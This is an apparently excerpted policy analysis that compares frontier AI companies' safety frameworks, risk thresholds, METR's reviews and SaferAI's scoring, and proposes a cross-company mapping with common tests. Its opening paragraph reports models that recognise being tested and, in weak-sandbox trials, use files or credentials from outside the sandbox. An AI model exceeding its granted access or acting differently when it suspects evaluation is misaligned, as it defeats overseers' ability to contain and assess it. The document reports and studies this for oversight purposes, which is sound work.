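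The other two companies' models also show signs of recognising tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. This complicates one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weak sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The new model may be much better behaved, but some of the improvement could come from recognising the test. thezvi says that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Google models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its results.

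### METR's review of Anthropic

METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and considered it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. Anthropic reports in the card that the model nearly completed an internal task, while earlier models had completed between half and three quarters of it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report in the autumn. As thezvi summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that risk was low. The weakness in methodology mattered because the public report understated the acceleration that METR found.

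Anthropic's estimates rose quickly during the same period. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the system card for Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times and a later card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. The figure for Mythos 5.2 was 1.88, but the verdict was still "not reached".

METR's findings have their own uncertainties. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that members of METR's team disagreed on some points. METR accepts no payment for its work, according to KSL, but it depends on AI companies for access to models and for the computing it uses in evaluations.

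METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that its review covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. None of the three companies' system cards gives outsiders a comparable view of models still in development. But Anthropic redacted parts of the review, including METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

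## When findings from different developers can be compared

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in cyber. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, described this as activating part of Anthropic's safety policy. The two thresholds are of different kinds, though the headlines alone might suggest otherwise. OpenAI had judged what one existing model could do to other people's computers, while Anthropic had judged how fast its own research was moving, partly from what it expected of future models.

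### Six conditions

Readers can compare two findings directly only if both companies asked the same question. The five categories suggest six conditions for this:

- **The same harm.** Google's CBRN results can depend on any of four kinds of weapon, while OpenAI's biological and chemical results cover two.
- **The same actor.** One route to OpenAI's Critical level in biology is a model that helps an expert. Anthropic's CB-2 is about a model that replaces an expert the team doesn't have.
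- **The same baseline.** A model adds more to the tools of 2021 than to the best AI models of 2023.
- **The same scale of harm.** OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Google hasn't published where its own starts.
- **The same state of the model.** A model that refuses dangerous requests can score far lower than a version of the same model trained not to refuse.
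- **The same meaning of crossing the threshold.** When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it claimed less than it did in September, when it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

If one company has no threshold for a risk, it has no verdict to compare with another company's. If both companies have thresholds that differ only in baseline or scale, a reader can often still draw a conclusion in one direction. A model that crosses the higher threshold must also have crossed the lower one, and a model below the lower threshold must also be below the higher one.

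Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold, for example, both concern people with basic technical training. CB-1 requires more harm, so a model that crosses it would almost certainly be High at OpenAI. But a High model might not cross CB-1, because it might help only with smaller attacks. If OpenAI reported "High" and Anthropic reported "CB-1 not reached", the two models could still have the same capabilities.

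This reasoning fails when each threshold is stricter in a different way. For automated research, Anthropic's replacement test may cover more staff than Google's, but it allows higher costs, so a model could meet either threshold without meeting the other.

### Fifteen pairings

The table applies the six conditions to the voluntary frameworks now in force and lists the conditions that fail. "Partly comparable" means that one company's finding supports some conclusion about the other's threshold, even if only in one direction. For automated research, "scale" means the size of the speed-up or the amount of work the model can take over.

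| Risk | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Partly comparable: baseline and scale, and for novel weapons also actor | Partly comparable: harm, actor, baseline and scale | CB-1 partly comparable: harm, actor, baseline and scale. CB-2 not comparable: actor |
| Cyber attack | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as Anthropic has no threshold | Partly comparable: actor, baseline and scale | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as Anthropic has no threshold |
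| Harmful manipulation | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as neither has a threshold | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as OpenAI has no threshold | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as Anthropic has no threshold |
| Automated AI research | Partly comparable: baseline and scale | Partly comparable: baseline and scale | Pace partly comparable: baseline and meaning of crossing. Replacement not comparable: scale |
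| Autonomy and misalignment | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as OpenAI has no threshold | Not comparable: meaning of crossing, as OpenAI has no threshold | Partly comparable: scale and state of the model |

None of the fifteen pairings meets all six conditions. Eight are at least partly comparable, and the other seven are not comparable. In all seven, at least one company has no threshold for the risk, so better tests alone would not make the verdicts comparable.

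In cyber, a model that OpenAI rates Critical would very probably reach Google's CCL. A model that reaches Google's CCL could still fall below OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI requires automation and Google doesn't.

Each company assesses automated research by comparing its models with its own staff or earlier pace. Suppose AI raises one company's yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, while another's stays at 27-fold. Only the first has doubled its pace, since it now makes two years' worth of its earlier progress in one, but the second is still progressing faster. Even if all three companies used the same wording, readers could not tell from their findings which company had the most advanced research.

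Anthropic can also count acceleration that it only expects, which Google's level excludes. Anthropic's November determination would therefore not by itself show that a company in the same position had reached Google's level.

Anthropic and Google both set a low standard of proof for misalignment. But Anthropic's threshold depends on how much access a system already has, while Google judges the model as it would be without additional safeguards. A model that crossed Anthropic's threshold would probably reach Google's too, but a model could reach Google's without crossing Anthropic's.

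### Capability, remaining risk and the quality of the rules

Someone who asks which company is safest may want to know whose model is least able to cause harm, whose model poses the least risk after safeguards, or who has the best rules. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates "enabling capability thresholds", which concern what a model could do without additional safeguards, from thresholds for deciding whether the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. Google makes a similar distinction between inherent and residual risk. To assess residual risk, Google may consider how many people will have access, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and which other models are available. None of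 these factors is a property of the model, so the same model's risk may be acceptable when only a few testers have access but not when the public does.

A more capable model can pose less risk once safeguards are in place, as an example with invented numbers shows. An attacker with unrestricted use of model A has a 10% chance of success, compared with 4% for model B. Model A's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and model B's stop half. If 1,000 people try to misuse each model, ten get past A's safeguards and one succeeds, while 500 get past B's and 20 succeed. Model A is two and a half times as dangerous without safeguards, but with them, model B leads to 20 times as many successful attacks. The shared virology and hacking tests measure only the danger without safeguards, which in this example is the 10% and the 4%.

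Amodei similarly writes that whether people can misuse a system depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. The companies now publish more about both. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to analyse the "remaining absolute risk" from each threat, and to acknowledge significant risk even where its own models add little to the industry's total. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases, which Google already required at its critical capability levels (CCLs). But the companies have no common standard for these arguments, and outsiders see only part of the evidence.

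A company with good rules also may not follow them. Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version in August. A company can also act cautiously without a rule, as Anthropic did when it delayed its newest model over hacking risks despite having no cyber threshold.

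### Scoring the frameworks

The xAI example comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

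| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. The median overall score was 18%. The researchers say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company could triple the median using only commitments that companies have already made.

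Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little. In the middle of the scale, scores rise in steps of 25 percentage points. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic by scoring one step higher on three of them. The order also depends on the weight given to governance. Without governance, the averages would be 33% for OpenAI, 29% for Anthropic and 23% for Google.

Scores also depend on what evidence the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google 20%, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, and that Google's contains more discretionary wording. Other assessments also gave credit for safety research and model cards.

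OpenAI scored 63% for coverage of known risks and Google scored 43%, although Google was the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four areas the researchers looked for. The researchers gave OpenAI credit for dividing autonomy into several risks, but these are Research Categories, for which OpenAI has no thresholds. A company can therefore score well for coverage in an area where it will never report that a model has crossed a threshold.

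The study is good evidence of how much each company promises on paper and how precisely, but it can't show whether the promises are adequate. The researchers point out that a company could score well for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. They also had to interpret a lot of ambiguous wording, though they published their reasoning for all 780 scores.

Only OpenAI's score still applies to its current framework. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 came out, and they assessed Google's framework before version 3.1. They left out Anthropic's compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive at the time. Anthropic has since removed cyber attack and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy, so anyone repeating the study would have to reconsider leaving out the compliance framework.

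### Comparing the texts

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the same twelve companies' policies side by side and records which of nine elements each one contains. Nine companies had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had safeguards for release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had all nine elements, so they were equal by this measure, whereas the SaferAI scores put Google well behind the other two.

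The two results are compatible because METR checked whether a policy contained an element but did not grade it. METR's review is most useful for looking up the exact wording, which is enough to check the harm, actor and stated baseline.

METR's summary table of risks is inconsistent. It lists cyber operations among the risks Anthropic covered in version 2.2 but omits OpenAI's Research Categories, although both companies were only studying these risks. Readers who relied on the table would think the two companies treated cyberattacks the same way and would miss OpenAI's work on autonomy. METR quotes the relevant passages from both companies correctly further down.

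METR updated the review in December 2025, so it covers OpenAI's current version but not the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google. This omission matters most for commitments to halt development, because Anthropic has since dropped its general commitment to stop. METR's index of the documents, *Published company policies*, lists version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer current.

### The industry's shared categories

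In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described an emerging consensus around three risk areas: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The third area included both misalignment and automated AI research. Every member's framework covered at least two of the three. This is weak agreement, since Anthropic would still meet that standard today without any cyber threshold.

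The members also differed on the scale of harm and the baseline for judging risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions. The Forum leaves open which baseline companies should use. If they fix their standard of acceptable risk at a past date, they could fall behind less careful rivals. If they count only the risk each model adds, the total risk could gradually rise.

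The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) also acknowledges that biological thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. The Forum's work can settle the members' terminology and where their lists overlap. It doesn't rank them, and an industry body is poorly placed to do so. The newest publication listed in the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* dates from June 2025, before any of the 2026 versions.

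*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research centre GovAI, covers a 2026 version of the framework. The commentary criticises the undefined line between significant and severe CBRN harm. It also calls the stealth threshold vague, because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The commentary assesses only one company, but it helps to explain why scale is a problem in most of Google's pairings.

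### The case for one list

The simplest remedy would be for all developers to adopt one list, so that auditors could ask every company the same questions. Anthropic concedes that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks countries should try to harmonise their standards of evidence, and that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. Third parties could make these decisions more consistently if the companies had common thresholds.

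A shared list would also make gaps visible, because an area that a company left out would appear as a blank in its report. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies monitored two to four areas of risk and didn't explain why they left others out.

Companies would also have less freedom to redefine their thresholds, because none could change a shared definition on its own. Stelling and colleagues warn that without change logs like Anthropic's, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment.

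Common headings, like those in the European Code, help with only the first of the six conditions, that the verdicts concern the same harm. To make their verdicts comparable, the companies would also have to agree on the other five.

### The case for several lists

That agreement may be premature. The companies still disagree about whether manipulation can cause severe harm, and about what mainly stops people from building new weapons. thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's earlier policy failed to create a consensus on how risky its models were, especially in biology. If experts can't agree on how dangerous a model is in biology, the area developers have studied most, a common threshold could make the evidence look more settled than it is.

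Comparing different lists also makes omissions easier to notice, such as OpenAI's lack of a category for manipulation, which Google has. Such comparisons matter because none of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored above 10% for looking for new areas of risk. But a company that wants to drop a category can also point to a rival that never had it.

Any fixed list of risk categories would become outdated. If the industry had adopted the three areas of consensus in June 2025, the list would have left out manipulation, which Google added to its own framework three months later. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo that compares the companies' frameworks with international standards for risk management, describes the frameworks as agile. Anthropic alone published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A standard that many companies and governments have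 to approve would probably change more slowly.

### A mapping and common tests

The companies could instead keep their own lists and publish a mapping between them. For each threshold, a company would name the nearest one at each of the other companies, give the versions it compared, and say which of the six conditions differ. For CB-1, Anthropic would name OpenAI's High threshold and note that the actors are similar but that Anthropic's scale of harm is higher. It would also have to state a baseline, which it doesn't do now. Where a threshold has no counterpart, the mapping would show a gap, and no company would have to add a threshold to fill it.

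Evaluators could also run the same tests on different developers' models, alongside the mapping. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also lists evaluations of Chinese models, which METR carried out without the developers' involvement. According to Foxxe Labs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*, METR began a pilot in February 2026 to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If METR used the same method at all four companies, it could compare their misalignment risk even though OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment.

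Evaluators would need to agree in advance on how to count refusals, how many attempts to allow and which version of a model to test. In biology, they could start from the Frontier Model Forum's classification of safety tests by method and subject, which would help them avoid comparing a question-and-answer test with a study of human participants. The Forum also aims to develop standardised protocols and reporting requirements.

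Most shared tests compare capabilities, so they can't establish which company's models pose less risk with safeguards in place. They can also go out of date faster than a list of categories. Astra, for example, scored 100% on the hacking test. Evaluators would have to replace the tests regularly and run the old and new ones together for a while to keep the results comparable.

A mapping with common tests seems the best choice for now, because it would give outsiders much of the benefit of a shared list even while the companies disagree about the threats. The main difficulty is that a company has little reason to publicize that its threshold is looser than a rival's, but regulators could require it to. California already makes large developers describe how they define and assess their thresholds, so requiring them to compare those thresholds with other developers' would be a modest addition.
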